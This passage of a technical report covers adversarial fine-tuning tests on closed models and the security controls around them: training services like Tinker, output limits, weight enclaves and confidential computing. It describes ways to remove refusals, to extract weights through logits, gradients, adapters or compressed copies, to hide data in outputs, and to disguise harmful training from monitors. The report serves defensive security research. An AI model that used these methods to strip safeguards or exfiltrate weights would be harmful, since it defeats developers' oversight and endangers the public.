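A tester can use gradients like this to search for embeddings that make a model comply, but the search leaves the weight at 3. Changing the weight requires its own gradient, which is the input times the gradient at the output, or 4. With a step size of 0.1, one update lowers the weight to 2.6 and the output to 5.2. In a model with many layers, the weight gradients depend on activations that neither call returns, and the tester couldn't write new weights to the server even with those gradients. The server must therefore update the weights itself, and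 RAND doesn't describe a call that does this.

### How Tinker divides the work

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, launched a commercial service called Tinker in October 2025 for customers who want to fine-tune open-weight models on the company's machines. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the customer writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer and contains the data, the training loop and the loss. The company's servers hold the model and do the heavy computation. Older services, such as OpenAI's, accept a dataset and train on it with the provider's own algorithm.

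Thinking Machines' *ServiceClient* and Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, two reference pages for programmers, describe the main calls:

1. **Create an adapter.** The customer names a model and chooses the adapter's width (32 by default) and which parts of the model it covers.
2. **Run forward and backward.** The customer sends tokens and the name of a loss. The server calculates the adapter's gradients and adds them to a running total.
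3. **Take an optimiser step.** The customer sends a learning rate, and the server uses the accumulated gradients to update the adapter.
4. **Save.** The server stores the adapter under a name, with an expiry date if the customer wants one.
5. **Sample.** The customer sends a prompt, and the server returns the altered model's answer.

Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* describes how customers can also write their own loss. The server first returns the log-probabilities of the tokens the customer chooses. The customer's computer calculates the loss and its slope with respect to each log-probability, then sends back only the slopes. Suppose two tokens have log-probabilities of −1 and −2, and the loss is the sum of their squares, or 5. The slopes are −2 and −4. The server then uses −2 times the first log-probability plus −4 times the second as its loss, which has the same gradient as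 the customer's loss at that point. The extra forward pass adds 50% to the computation and can triple the waiting time, but none of the customer's code runs on the server that holds the weights.

Thinking Machines made its training service, Tinker, generally available on 12 December 2025. The same day, it added more models, including Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and support for image inputs. It has since added a second optimiser. Tinker's launch documentation listed full fine-tuning as a planned feature, but a year later the service still trains only adapters.

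All the models on Tinker are open, so the service has few secrets to protect. It matters for closed models because a developer could copy the design for its own staff.

### An attack on refusals, call by call

Suppose a developer runs such a service for a closed model, and the safety team wants to know how much reinforcement learning it takes to remove the refusals. The tester's program creates an adapter and asks the server for eight answers to each harmful request. The server returns the text and the log-probability of every token. A judge on the tester's machine scores the answers for compliance, and the program subtracts the average score of each group of eight from the scores in that group.

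The program sends the tokens back with these scores and the original log-probabilities, and selects the importance sampling loss. For each token, the server divides its current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer, then multiplies the result by the score. A token whose probability has risen from 20% to 25% therefore counts for 1.25 times its score. This corrects for any change in the adapter since the answer was written. An optimiser step follows, and the program starts again with new answers.

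The program periodically saves the adapter and tests it on new harmful requests and general questions to track the attack from start to finish. To search for the best settings, it creates more adapters, and one server can run many of them at once on a single copy of the model.

The tester sets the learning rate at every step and decides the order of the examples. Both choices mattered when Qi and colleagues broke RepNoise by shuffling the data and TAR by raising the learning rate more gradually. A tester who could only upload a dataset to a fixed algorithm might have missed both weaknesses.

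Tinker lets customers download their finished adapters. The company loses little by this, since anyone can download the original models too. A developer with a closed model would have good reason to forbid such downloads, because someone who had an adapter that removes refusals and later stole the weights could use it without further training.

Testers would lose fairly little. They could still train, sample from and compare their adapters on the server. A second team could repeat the tests there, because Tinker already has access tokens that let another account load a saved adapter. But testers could no longer examine the adapter to see how the attack had worked, or run the altered model with software that the service doesn't support.

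### Which attacks such a service can run

The table applies the access needs of each attack to a service with Tinker's calls and no downloads.

| Attack | Possible with Tinker's calls? | What the developer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, on harmful or harmless data | Yes, with an adapter | Nothing |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards compliance | Yes, with an adapter | Nothing |
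| Fine-tuning of all the weights | No | A separate copy of the weights for each run, kept on the server |
| Search for harmful embeddings | No | RAND's forward and backward calls |
| Removal of a refusal direction | No | A function that averages activations, finds the direction and makes the edit |
| Pruning | No | Fixed scoring programs that don't reveal which weights or neurons they removed |
| Merging of adapters | No | A function that combines saved adapters |
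| Quantization | No | A choice of the number of bits |
| New attacks that a researcher finds by studying the weights | No | Direct access, which defeats the purpose |

The two attacks that work without additions to the service are what most researchers mean by adversarial fine-tuning, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning for its worst-case test. But removing a refusal direction is among the known attacks that need the least compute, and it defeated SEAM, a defence designed to resist fine-tuning. A service that didn't support this attack would leave a large gap in testing, but the server could make the necessary rank-one edit itself.

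Attackers also combine methods, so the added functions would have to work on adapters that a tester has already trained. The functions in the table also cover only published attacks. Rosati and colleagues found that splitting a matrix into several undoes their own defence, SpecDef. A developer could now offer this attack as a fixed function too, but a tester confined to the service would have had trouble discovering it.

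### Whether adapters make the attack too weak

If training an adapter is a weaker attack than training all the weights, a service limited to adapters will make models look safer than they are. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports the most detailed comparison, although the company sells adapter training and so has an interest in the result. Its researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with adapters of width 1 to 512 and with full fine-tuning, searching for the best learning rate each time.

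For supervised fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, wide adapters reached the same loss as full fine-tuning in the same number of steps. Narrow adapters kept up at first, then learned more slowly after a point that depended on their width. Adapters sometimes did worse with large batches. They also did worse when they covered only the attention layers, even with as many trainable weights as adapters on the other layers.

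In reinforcement learning, even adapters of width 1 matched full fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this to how little information a reward contains. They trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each. If each answer's reward carries one bit, the adapter has to absorb only about 320,000 bits, and a width-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights. The same reasoning suggests that a narrow adapter is enough to remove refusals with rewards, particularly since Russinovich and colleagues removed them with a single prompt.

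These experiments used ordinary instructions and mathematics, but attacks on refusals give similar results. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that after ordinary adapter training on data that was 5% openly harmful, attacks succeeded on 94–96% of harmful requests. SaLoRA, a method that restricts the adapter to protect safety, lowered this only to 84% on a Llama model and 88% on a Qwen model. But full fine-tuning was the stronger attack on seven of the 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested, so a developer can't assume that testing with adapters is enough for its own model.

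The case for adapters is weaker when the attacker wants to teach a model new knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning, the amount to learn grows with the number of tokens. The long attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models used 305 million tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, an adapter of Tinker's default width has about 88 million weights, or one for every three and a half tokens. That might be too few to absorb the material efficiently. An adapter of width 256 would have 700 million weights.

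Other researchers doubt that LoRA and full fine-tuning are equivalent even when their scores match. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods change the structure of the weight matrices in very different ways. A defence could therefore resist one better than the other, and TAR resisted adapter training unevenly.

Fireworks AI's *three tests to run before you switch from LoRa to FullFT* cites a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues in which adapters trailed full fine-tuning on code and mathematics but preserved more of the original model. Fireworks, which sells both kinds of training, also points out that a model can reach almost zero loss and still fail at tasks where one wrong decision ruins the answer. Writing a working cyberattack is probably such a task. *LoRA Without Regret* compared losses in its supervised experiments, so it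 could have missed failures of this kind.

A tester can also weaken the attack by accident by setting the learning rate too low. Adapters need a rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning does, and Thinking Machines' *LoRA primer* warns that people often forget to raise it when they switch from full fine-tuning. A safety team that made this mistake could conclude that a fragile safeguard was strong.

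The developer can avoid the problem by offering full fine-tuning on the server. Together AI and Fireworks AI already do so with similar calls, according to Together AI's *Client SDK Overview* and Fireworks AI's documentation. Full fine-tuning costs more because it usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the model, and testers can no longer share one copy of the weights. Each run also leaves another complete model on the server for the security team to protect. A reasonable compromise would be to use adapters for most tests of refusals and pay for full fine-tuning when testing whether dangerous knowledge is gone.

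### What the answers reveal about the weights

A server that never releases its weights can still reveal them through the results it returns. For example, if a layer multiplies its input by a matrix with rows (2, 5) and (−1, 3), the input (1, 0) produces (2, −1), the first column of the matrix, and (0, 1) produces (5, 3), the second. A backward call reveals the rows in the same way, since the output gradient (1, 0) returns (2, 5), the first row. Anyone allowed to make forward and backward calls on a single layer could copy it in a few thousand queries.

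This is much harder with RAND's calls because they run through the whole model. The model applies nonlinear steps between the matrices, so the answers mix the effects of all the layers. The last matrix is more exposed because it turns the final activations directly into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the last matrix of commercial models through their public interfaces. This matrix multiplies the final activation to give a score for each token. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the final activation is a single number *h*, and the matrix is a column with entries 2, 1 and 0. The scores are then (2, 1, 0) when *h* is 1 and (6, 3, 0) when *h* is 3. An attacker who can't see *h* can still see that every list of scores is a multiple of (2, 1, 0), which gives the column except for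 its scale.

In a real model, *h* might have 10,000 entries and the vocabulary 100,000 tokens. Each list of scores then has 100,000 entries, but the lists vary in only 10,000 independent directions. With enough lists, an attacker can work out the number of directions, which is the model's width, and recover the matrix up to an unknown change of coordinates. The attack also works without direct access to the full scores, which Carlini and colleagues reconstructed from more limited outputs, such as the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens.

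A matrix of that size has a billion entries, only 0.1% of the weights in a trillion-weight model, and RAND doubts that even 1% of the weights would be useful to a thief. But testers need log-probabilities for reinforcement learning and custom loss functions, and Tinker returns them for any tokens the customer names. A more cautious service could keep log-probabilities on the server. Tinker's newest reinforcement learning method works somewhat like this. It records information about each answer on the server, and the training call refers to that information by number.

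RAND also warns that an engineer could easily extract the weights if the server ran the model with an arbitrary loss function and returned the loss. Such a function could return one weight at a time. Tinker's original method for custom losses avoids this danger because the customer's function never reaches the server.

In late 2026, Thinking Machines began testing a faster method that uploads the function. The function may use only mathematical operations on the log-probabilities and on data the customer supplies, and the software rejects anything else. If this check works, the function can reveal only information already contained in the log-probabilities.

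Adapters may reveal more about a model's weights than its answers do. An adapter's gradients depend on the activations at each layer and on the original weights above that layer, so someone with enough gradients, or enough adapters saved after single steps, could start to solve for those weights. For a refusal-direction edit, half of the adapter is calculated directly from the original matrix. An adapter of width 32 for an 8-billion-weight model has about 1% as many numbers as the model, so 40 trials with five saved versions each would produce more than twice as many numbers as the model has. Nobody seems to have published a test of how much of the model someone could reconstruct from these files. Until somebody does, it would be prudent to forbid adapter downloads and withhold the gradients, which Thinking Machines' reference page lists among the results of a forward-backward call.

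### How much work could move to such a service

Buck Shlegeris argues in Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control and security* that AI companies should build services like Tinker for their own staff. Redwood is a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. It got early access to Tinker in return for bug reports and the use of its name in the launch announcement.

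Shlegeris's informed guess is that 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at leading AI companies do it with programs that run on machines holding the weights. Such a program could save a copy of the weights, which its author might then smuggle out in pieces. It could also train or run a model without leaving any record, and a researcher might use it this way to practise tricking a model that the company relies on to monitor other systems. He has the same worries about AI agents that do research inside these companies.

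He estimates that most machine-learning research at these companies, perhaps the vast majority, doesn't need direct access to the weights of powerful models. Researchers could use the service to study reinforcement learning and how training affects a model's personality, and they could use small models or early checkpoints for work on optimisers, efficiency and perhaps quantization. Even if a tenth of researchers still needed direct access, he thinks the change would be a big improvement, because the security team could concentrate on that tenth.

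These are one outsider's estimates, and he raises some doubts himself. The service might use computing power less efficiently than direct training because each step has to cross a network, although it gains some efficiency by handling many users' adapters together. Researchers could also try to hack the servers, but he thinks securing them is far easier than securing weights that hundreds of people can access.

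The main exception he names is research on a model's internals. This exception matters more for tampering tests than for most work, because finding a refusal direction, pruning neurons and changing activations are all research of this kind. A developer could add functions for these attacks, but each addition makes the service more complicated, and a combination of individually safe functions may be unsafe.

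For example, one function might let testers add a vector to the activations at one layer and read the model's answer. Another might return the average activations at the next layer, which reveals little if testers can request only a few averages. A tester with both functions can add a tiny vector that changes only the first entry of the activations, then compare the average with and without it. The difference shows how the layer between the two points responds to that entry. Repeating this for every entry gives a close approximation of what the layer does to typical inputs, just as the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) revealed the small matrix above.

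RAND advises that any code with access to the weights should offer only simple forms of access. A training service could follow this advice by making each attack a single function that takes the tester's requests and returns only the altered model's answers. The server would find the refusal direction, edit the model and answer the test questions without showing the tester any activations. This is safer than a general tool for working with activations, but it limits the tester to attacks that the security team has already approved.

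### Permission to train a model for harm

A company that runs a training service will want to stop people from using it to build dangerous models. RAND's SL3 measures include blocking jailbreaks and questions about dangerous content, and suspending accounts after severe attempts. An adversarial fine-tuning test consists almost entirely of such material. If the service blocks the tester's data, the result shows that the filter works, but not what someone who stole the weights could do.

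The safety team therefore needs two kinds of account. It can use an ordinary account to play a hostile customer or employee and try to get harmful training past the filters. To test the weights themselves, it needs a second account with the filters off. RAND advises against any separate interface that escapes monitoring, so the service should still record every call from the second account and limit what leaves the server. The account could also be tied to one project and expire when the test ends. It is still dangerous, because whoever controls it can produce a helpful-only version of the company's best model within hours. But they can't download that model, so giving someone this account is considerably safer than giving them a checkpoint.

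Thinking Machines hasn't published an arrangement of this kind for outside users. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes hosted fine-tuning as a stage between selling a model's answers and publishing its weights, because the provider can watch how people use the model and withdraw access. It recommends fine-tuning access for vetted defenders and deeper access for vetted safety researchers. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for projects on topics that include tamper-resistant training and using adversarial fine-tuning to estimate worst-case risk. That is a small fraction of the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed for an attacker.

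Yet the grants have no stated exemption for harmful training. According to Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), recipients use the service under its separate terms of use, like other customers. The company may well give permission privately, but a researcher planning such a test would want it in writing. Government employees outside universities can't apply, which excludes staff at bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

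Thinking Machines ran a test of this sort on its own models before releasing the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. It fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests and tested them on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber tasks. The fine-tuned versions performed about as well as existing open models. Inkling is therefore an exception to Casper and colleagues' observation that developers other than OpenAI don't report such tests, although the company doesn't mention also training these versions in the dangerous subjects themselves.

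Separate accounts don't stop a researcher without permission from disguising harmful training as something innocent. Shlegeris calls this covert malicious fine-tuning and says it is unclear whether anyone can prevent or detect it. The attack that taught GPT-4 a code from harmless text got past OpenAI's checks this way. A safety team with both kinds of account could at least measure the problem by training one adapter openly and another covertly, then checking which the monitors catch.

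## Testing inside a sealed environment with limited output

Testers using a training service can run only the attacks that its calls support. RAND's two other suggestions for SL3 give researchers far more freedom with the weights but restrict what can leave the environment. Researchers may run their own code, even code that reads every weight, because too little data can get out to make up a copy of them.

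Limiting outgoing data works only because weights take up so much space. Redwood Research's 2024 *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* noted that they are much larger than the emails and source code companies usually have to protect. A strict enough limit might stop a thief who fully controlled the servers. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around its weights. It expected eventually to set limits so low that a thief would struggle to get a model out before the company noticed.

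### RAND's server and isolated room

RAND's server has two connections. Researchers upload code and data through one, and the server returns results through the other at a capped rate, such as 400 KB an hour. A tester could upload a fine-tuning program, a harmful dataset and a judge model. The program would train all the weights, save the altered checkpoint on the server, have the judge score its answers and send back a page of numbers. The tester could also plot the weights, look for patterns and try an unpublished attack, which a training service doesn't allow.

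RAND states that researchers on such a server can read only "about 100 bits per second", but 400 KB an hour is about 890 bits a second (400,000 × 8 / 3,600). RAND may have meant bytes, since 400 KB an hour is about 111 bytes a second. That is 111 characters of plain text a second, faster than anyone reads, so one person could work at a text terminal and hardly notice the limit. Fifty people sharing the connection would get about two characters a second each.

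In RAND's isolated room, researchers work on a computer or network with no outside connections. They can run any code and look at as much output as they like, but can't bring storage or other electronic devices in or out. The protection depends on how little a person can carry out in memory or on paper. Someone who copied one hexadecimal digit (four bits) a second from the screen would take out about 14 KB in an eight-hour day. A hidden camera would be much faster, and RAND warns that it may become harder to make sure nobody is carrying one.

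The room is the better of the two environments for inventing attacks, because the researcher can look at anything and respond immediately. It also costs more, because a leading model doesn't fit on one computer and the developer would have to isolate a whole cluster of processors. RAND considers this approach difficult to scale.

At SL4, RAND moves the limit from software into hardware, for instance by using cables with limited data capacity, so that an intruder who takes over the server can't remove the limit by rewriting software. The hardware limit covers every continuous connection between the protected machines and the outside world, and RAND suggests capping the total data transferred at perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year. Staff also run software inside the environment that repeatedly attempts to escape, to test the isolation.

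Under SL4, it seems researchers could no longer send in any code they like, because all outside connections have to pass through simple, specialised hardware that accepts only requests for answers and, if necessary, for training. Testers would have to run new code on the weights from inside the environment.

At SL5, RAND expects research that needs direct access to the weights, including some interpretability work, to take place on a completely isolated network. Several people must review and approve anything that leaves, and the total can't exceed 50 GB a month.

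### How long a theft would take

A model with 500 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 1 TB. At 400 KB an hour, the server lets out about 3.5 GB a year, or 0.35% of the model. This is well within RAND's other example of a limit, 1% a year, or 10 GB.

RAND then suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 GB a month, with a hard limit of, for example, 50 accounts. Together these quotas come to 600 GB a year, which is 60% of the model and 60 times the 1% example.

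Models still work fairly well when each weight is reduced from 16 bits to four, so RAND advises developers to assume that a thief would copy a 4-bit version. For this model, that version takes up 250 GB. One dishonest researcher with a monthly quota of 1 GB would need almost 21 years to get it out, while an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need five months.

A thief may need even less than 250 GB. Many large models consist partly of separate "experts", only some of which are used for any given token, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous abilities. A quarter of this model at four bits per weight is 62.5 GB, and so is the whole model at one bit per weight.

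| Limit on output | Total in a year | Time to release 250 GB | Time to release 62.5 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour (SL3 example) | 3.5 GB | 71 years | 18 years |
| 1% of the weights a year (SL3 example) | 10 GB | 25 years | 6 years |
| 5% of the weights a year (SL4 example) | 50 GB | 5 years | 15 months |
| 50 GB a month (50 SL3 quotas, or RAND's SL5 cap) | 600 GB | 5 months | 5 weeks |

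RAND's SL5 cap is no stricter than the 50 quotas, so at that level the people who review each transfer provide most of the protection. RAND also limits each disc or other transfer device to a hundredth of the weights. A thief would have to get at least 25 discs of 10 GB past the reviewers to steal the 4-bit copy.

RAND recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, as a safety margin. By that rule, the 1 TB model counts as 100 GB, and a 1% limit allows 1 GB a year for all users combined. The 400 KB rate is 3.5 times that limit, and the quotas are 600 times that limit. A developer that copied RAND's examples without doing this arithmetic could set a much looser limit than RAND's advice implies.

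A slow theft also gives the security team more time to notice. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes the team has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the thief each day, so a theft lasting *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 0.1%, a five-month theft succeeds about 86% of the time and a five-year theft about 16%. The fixed daily chance is a simplification, since a thief who takes more data each day is presumably easier to catch.

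### How compression shrinks the margin

Companies compress models so that they run cheaply, which limits how much they can compress them. A thief can compress the weights much further and repair some of the damage by retraining the model. Brown and colleagues tested this by reducing a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After retraining, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, compared with 56.5% for the original. The retraining used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although their figures give 14-fold.

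If such compression worked on the 1 TB model, the weights would shrink to about 72 GB, and stealing them under the SL4 limit would take about 17 months instead of five years. With a 0.1% daily chance of detection, the thief's chance of success would rise from 16% to 59%.

It is unclear whether compressing a model this much would work. When Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 7 billion weights to 1.5 bits per weight, its MMLU score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, though they retrained it on only a twentieth as much text. They suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, because they were able to shrink a 70-billion-weight model to 0.1 bits per weight and still closely approximate its original weights. But they only compared the weights and didn't run full evaluations of the compressed model, so nobody knows whether it would have been useful.

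A cautious developer would still allow for compression to 0.1 bits per weight, which would shrink the 1 TB model to about 6 GB. Transferring that much data out would take less than eight months under a 1% limit. At the 400 KB rate it would take about 21 months, by which time newer models would probably have overtaken this one.

Brown and colleagues also tried training a model so that its weights would be harder to compress, but this increased the compressed size by only 3–10%. They had more success with a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. It survived a short round of ordinary fine-tuning, but they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. A developer could watermark the copy in a test environment, which might help trace a theft but wouldn't prevent one.

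### What a tampering test has to send out

How much these limits hamper a safety team depends on what the team needs to take out of the environment. A test on the scale of Hossain and colleagues' benchmark would include eight fine-tuning attacks with 40 trials each, or 320 runs. In each run, the team might record the loss at each of 1,000 steps and measure ten scores at each of 21 points. It might also put 300 harmful requests to each altered model and get answers of about 500 tokens, or 2 KB, each.

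| Output | Size | Time at 400 KB an hour | Should it leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores from 320 runs | 270 KB | 40 minutes | Yes |
| All loss curves | 1.3 MB | 3 hours | Yes, after rounding |
| 300 answers from one altered model | 600 KB | 1.5 hours | A sample |
| 300 answers from each of the 320 final models | 192 MB | 20 days | No; score them inside |
| One adapter of width 32 | About 2.3 GB | 8 months | No |
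| One altered checkpoint | 1 TB | 285 years | No |

Testers can compare defences, find the best attack settings and plot how a safeguard fails over time using only the scores and loss curves, which would take an afternoon to transfer off the server. They also need to read some answers, because an automatic judge can score confident nonsense as dangerous help. Fifty answers from each of the ten most harmful models come to 1 MB, which takes two and a half hours to transfer.

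Saving every answer would be impractical because the answers from all 21 points in each run would come to 4 GB, more than the server can release in a year. Models that reason at length before answering would add to the total, since 10,000 tokens of reasoning take up about 40 KB. The judge therefore has to run on the same server as the altered model. This is easy on RAND's server, which doesn't limit what researchers bring in.

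The adapter's size is roughly estimated, assuming a model with 100 layers, each 20,000 numbers wide, and an adapter on every large matrix. Adapters for small models are much smaller. Rinberg (2026), in *Text compression can help secure model weights*, gives a range of 10 to 200 MB, which would take between a day and three weeks to send out of the environment. Even an adapter that fits the limit should stay in the environment, for the same reasons that a training service for a closed model shouldn't let testers download one.

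Size isn't a good enough test for other outputs either. In the same model, a refusal direction is a list of 20,000 numbers that would take six minutes to send out, but it is a ready-made attack. The activations for a single token, across all layers, take up 4 MB and would need ten hours. A researcher studying them should do the analysis inside and send out a graph, which would use 15 minutes of the allowance as a 100 KB image.

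Reviewers also have to consider what a file could conceal. Anybody can check that a table of 320 harm scores looks sensible, but an adapter is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, and a dishonest researcher could replace some of them with the model's weights. Even a loss curve can hide data in digits that nobody reads. Rounding each 32-bit value to three digits leaves about ten bits, which removes more than two-thirds of the space available for hidden data.

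Written answers can also carry hidden data in their choice of words. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) checked answers against a trusted run of the model, which cut the data a thief could hide this way to under 0.5% of the traffic. In a tampering test, the trusted run would have to use the altered model.

### The dispute over output limits

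RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on output. Some considered them an extremely useful protection that a company could adopt without much harm to legitimate work. Others thought them ineffective and impossible to adopt without severe harm.

Part of the disagreement may come from people having different servers in mind. A company that serves the public has to send answers to its customers. Rinberg estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size, so an output limit high enough for the customers would delay a thief by roughly a day. The test described above needs only a few megabytes of output, so both objections are weak in that case, at least as long as the weights remain very large.

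Rinberg estimates, from a survey of about 20 colleagues who work on AI safety, that a team doing everyday research with AI produces 5 GB of output a week through its requests and AI agents, about 75 times what RAND's server would let out. He and his co-authors compressed chatbot conversations to between 9% and 18% of their size by having a language model predict each next token and storing only what it failed to predict. If the team's traffic compressed equally well, it would still be 7 to 13 times the limit. A safety team would therefore need to keep tampering tests separate from its ordinary use of the model, or the agents would use up the output allowance.

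In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, still recommends output limits, together with vetted interfaces, and reserves isolated networks for the most flexible kinds of access.

### Weight enclaves

The draft *SL5 Standard* of March 2026 combines limited output with strict control over input. It calls for an SL5 network with no connection to the outside world. Inside that network are weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks that hold the most sensitive models. Thiergart and colleagues list training, fine-tuning and interpretability among the work that belongs in an enclave. Each enclave occupies a single site, and hardware caps the rate at which data can leave. Anything too large for the connection has to travel on encrypted physical media.

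The draft leaves open how low the cap should be, since that depends on the size of the model and the attackers a company expects. It also notes that the method assumes the model is much larger than the results that need to leave, and that companies will need other controls where this isn't true. To save bandwidth, it recommends processing results before they leave, such as by combining them or removing the model's reasoning. A tampering test can follow this advice by sending out scores instead of transcripts.

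Weight enclaves are much less convenient for inventing attacks than RAND's SL3 server. They run only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed, and researchers can't write and run code interactively inside them. If a researcher noticed that an attack was failing because the first few updates were too large, as happened with TAR, they could change a line on RAND's server and try again within minutes. In an enclave, the changed program would first have to pass testing and be signed. If approval took two days and an attack needed 15 revisions, the researcher would spend a month waiting.

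A team could avoid some of the delay by getting approval for a general attack program that reads its settings from a file. The learning rate, the order of the examples and the layers to edit would then count as data, so a search over 40 combinations would need only one approval. A kind of attack the program didn't include, such as splitting matrices to undo SpecDef, would still need separate approval. The team could also develop new attacks on less sensitive models, which the draft keeps outside the enclaves, and submit only the finished program.

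Screening the attack data could cause another delay. The draft requires companies to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it for poisoned examples and jailbreak attempts before it enters the network. A harmful fine-tuning dataset is likely to set off the filter, and people would then have to review it. The draft doesn't mention an exception for safety tests, so a company adopting it should probably write one.

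These restrictions help because an output limit alone can't stop an intruder from sabotaging a model or sending out a small but valuable secret. But they also hinder safety research. A company could reduce this problem by developing attacks in RAND's isolated room and using an enclave to run the finished ones on its most sensitive model.

### Confidential computing and its gaps

A company can encrypt weights on a disk or in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt them before it can use them. Anyone who controls the machine at that moment may be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the processor set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the operating system and administrators can't read. The processor can also produce a signed record of the software it started with, which another computer can check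 before sending it anything secret.

RAND includes the technique at SL4, with several conditions. The protected area must generate the key that encrypts the weights and never release it. It must also resist physical attacks and run only signed code that the company has specified and audited in advance. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and returns only the answer. A tampering test would need additional audited programs that train or edit the model and keep the altered weights inside the protected area.

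If researchers can run any code they like, the output limit is still necessary with confidential computing. Confidential computing keeps the weights from people who control the machine, but a program inside the protected area can read them, and a dishonest researcher could write that program. RAND's server therefore needs the limit even if its hardware works perfectly.

The experts who disagreed about output limits overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, although in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for routine use on the processors that run AI models. The hardware still had gaps in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell processors rely on a separate central processor to isolate memory and verify code, so a weakness there could expose the weights. Commercial designs also aren't built to resist physical attacks, a serious omission when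 the suspected thief may work in the building.

Programs that are harmless alone can be dangerous in combination, as can the functions of a training service. Suppose a company approves one program that copies weights between parts of memory to save checkpoints, and another that sends out whatever is stored in the location for answers. Current processors wouldn't stop an intruder who can choose the order in which the programs run from copying weights to that location and then sending them out as an answer.

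The draft suggests having the processor check that programs run in an approved order, or merging several steps into one program that the company has verified as a whole. It leaves open whether either would be practical for fine-tuning and interpretability, where researchers keep changing the steps. RAND proposes a stricter device for SL5, a tamper-proof module that holds the weights and can only fine-tune the model and answer prompts. In 2024, RAND knew of no working example and hadn't settled how to keep users from extracting weights through the gradients.

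Developers can't add these features to processors they already own. Thiergart and colleagues list whether suitable processors will arrive in time as another open question, warning that chip makers need years to develop the features and must include them before finalising a design. Nevo wants the US government to fund the research. Until such hardware exists, a company that wants to run tampering tests on its best model has to rely mainly on isolation, output limits and review of what leaves the environment.

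## Testing on smaller, earlier or public models instead

A developer can avoid most of these controls by adversarially fine-tuning a small model, an early checkpoint or a publicly available model instead, without moving its most valuable weights. Almost any model will do for debugging an attack program. But a team testing whether the frontier model's safeguards hold needs some reason to think that the results would be the same on a substitute.

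### OpenAI's two stand-ins

OpenAI developed its worst-case training partly on o4-mini. It first showed METR preliminary results and transcripts from that model, then ran the experiments on gpt-oss after outside reviewers had commented. Some of the most useful comments, such as those on ProtocolQA, concerned faults in the tests and the data. Such faults show up on any reasonably capable model, so using o4-mini as a stand-in is easy to defend here.

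o4-mini was also a good choice, because a stand-in should be at least as capable as the model it replaces. The research group Epoch AI gives o4-mini about 147 points on its index of general ability and gpt-oss-120b about 141, though the margins of error overlap. Wallace and colleagues found the two about equally good at biology once neither refused, so judging gpt-oss-120b by o4-mini would have given roughly the right answer. However, this is only one pair of models, and the conditions for using a stand-in were about as favourable as possible, since both came from the same company and were released four months apart.

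Wallace and colleagues ran all their tests on the second stand-in, a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss itself. They say its abilities were similar to the finished model's but warn that the figures aren't exactly comparable with those in the model card. The visible differences are small, but they may explain the conflicting Tacit Knowledge results.

Testing a near-final checkpoint of a closed model saves time but doesn't reduce the risk from theft, since a thief would value it almost as much as the finished model. An early checkpoint is safer to hand out, but it may have no refusals to attack, because developers usually add them late in training. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the same tampering attack on early and final checkpoints of a frontier model, so it is unclear how early a checkpoint can be and still give useful results.

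### Whether refusals come off more easily in larger models

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Each attack used 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful. Larger models generally picked up more harmful behaviour. After five passes through the data, the rise in harm score, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.063 greater for each unit of the logarithm of model size. If that is the natural logarithm, the rise was about 0.15 greater for a model ten times as large.

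The Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend, possibly because its smallest model was unusually vulnerable. Bowen and colleagues also used one learning rate for every open model, and a rate that suits a large model may be wrong for a small one.

Hossain and colleagues searched for the best settings on each model and found smaller differences between model sizes. After adapter training on 64 harmful examples, the harm score was 0.81 for Qwen3-8B and 0.86 for Qwen3-32B. For the Llama 3 chat models, it was 0.83 with 8 billion weights and 0.93 with 70 billion. Under a form of jailbreak-tuning, the two Qwen models scored 0.89 and 0.88.

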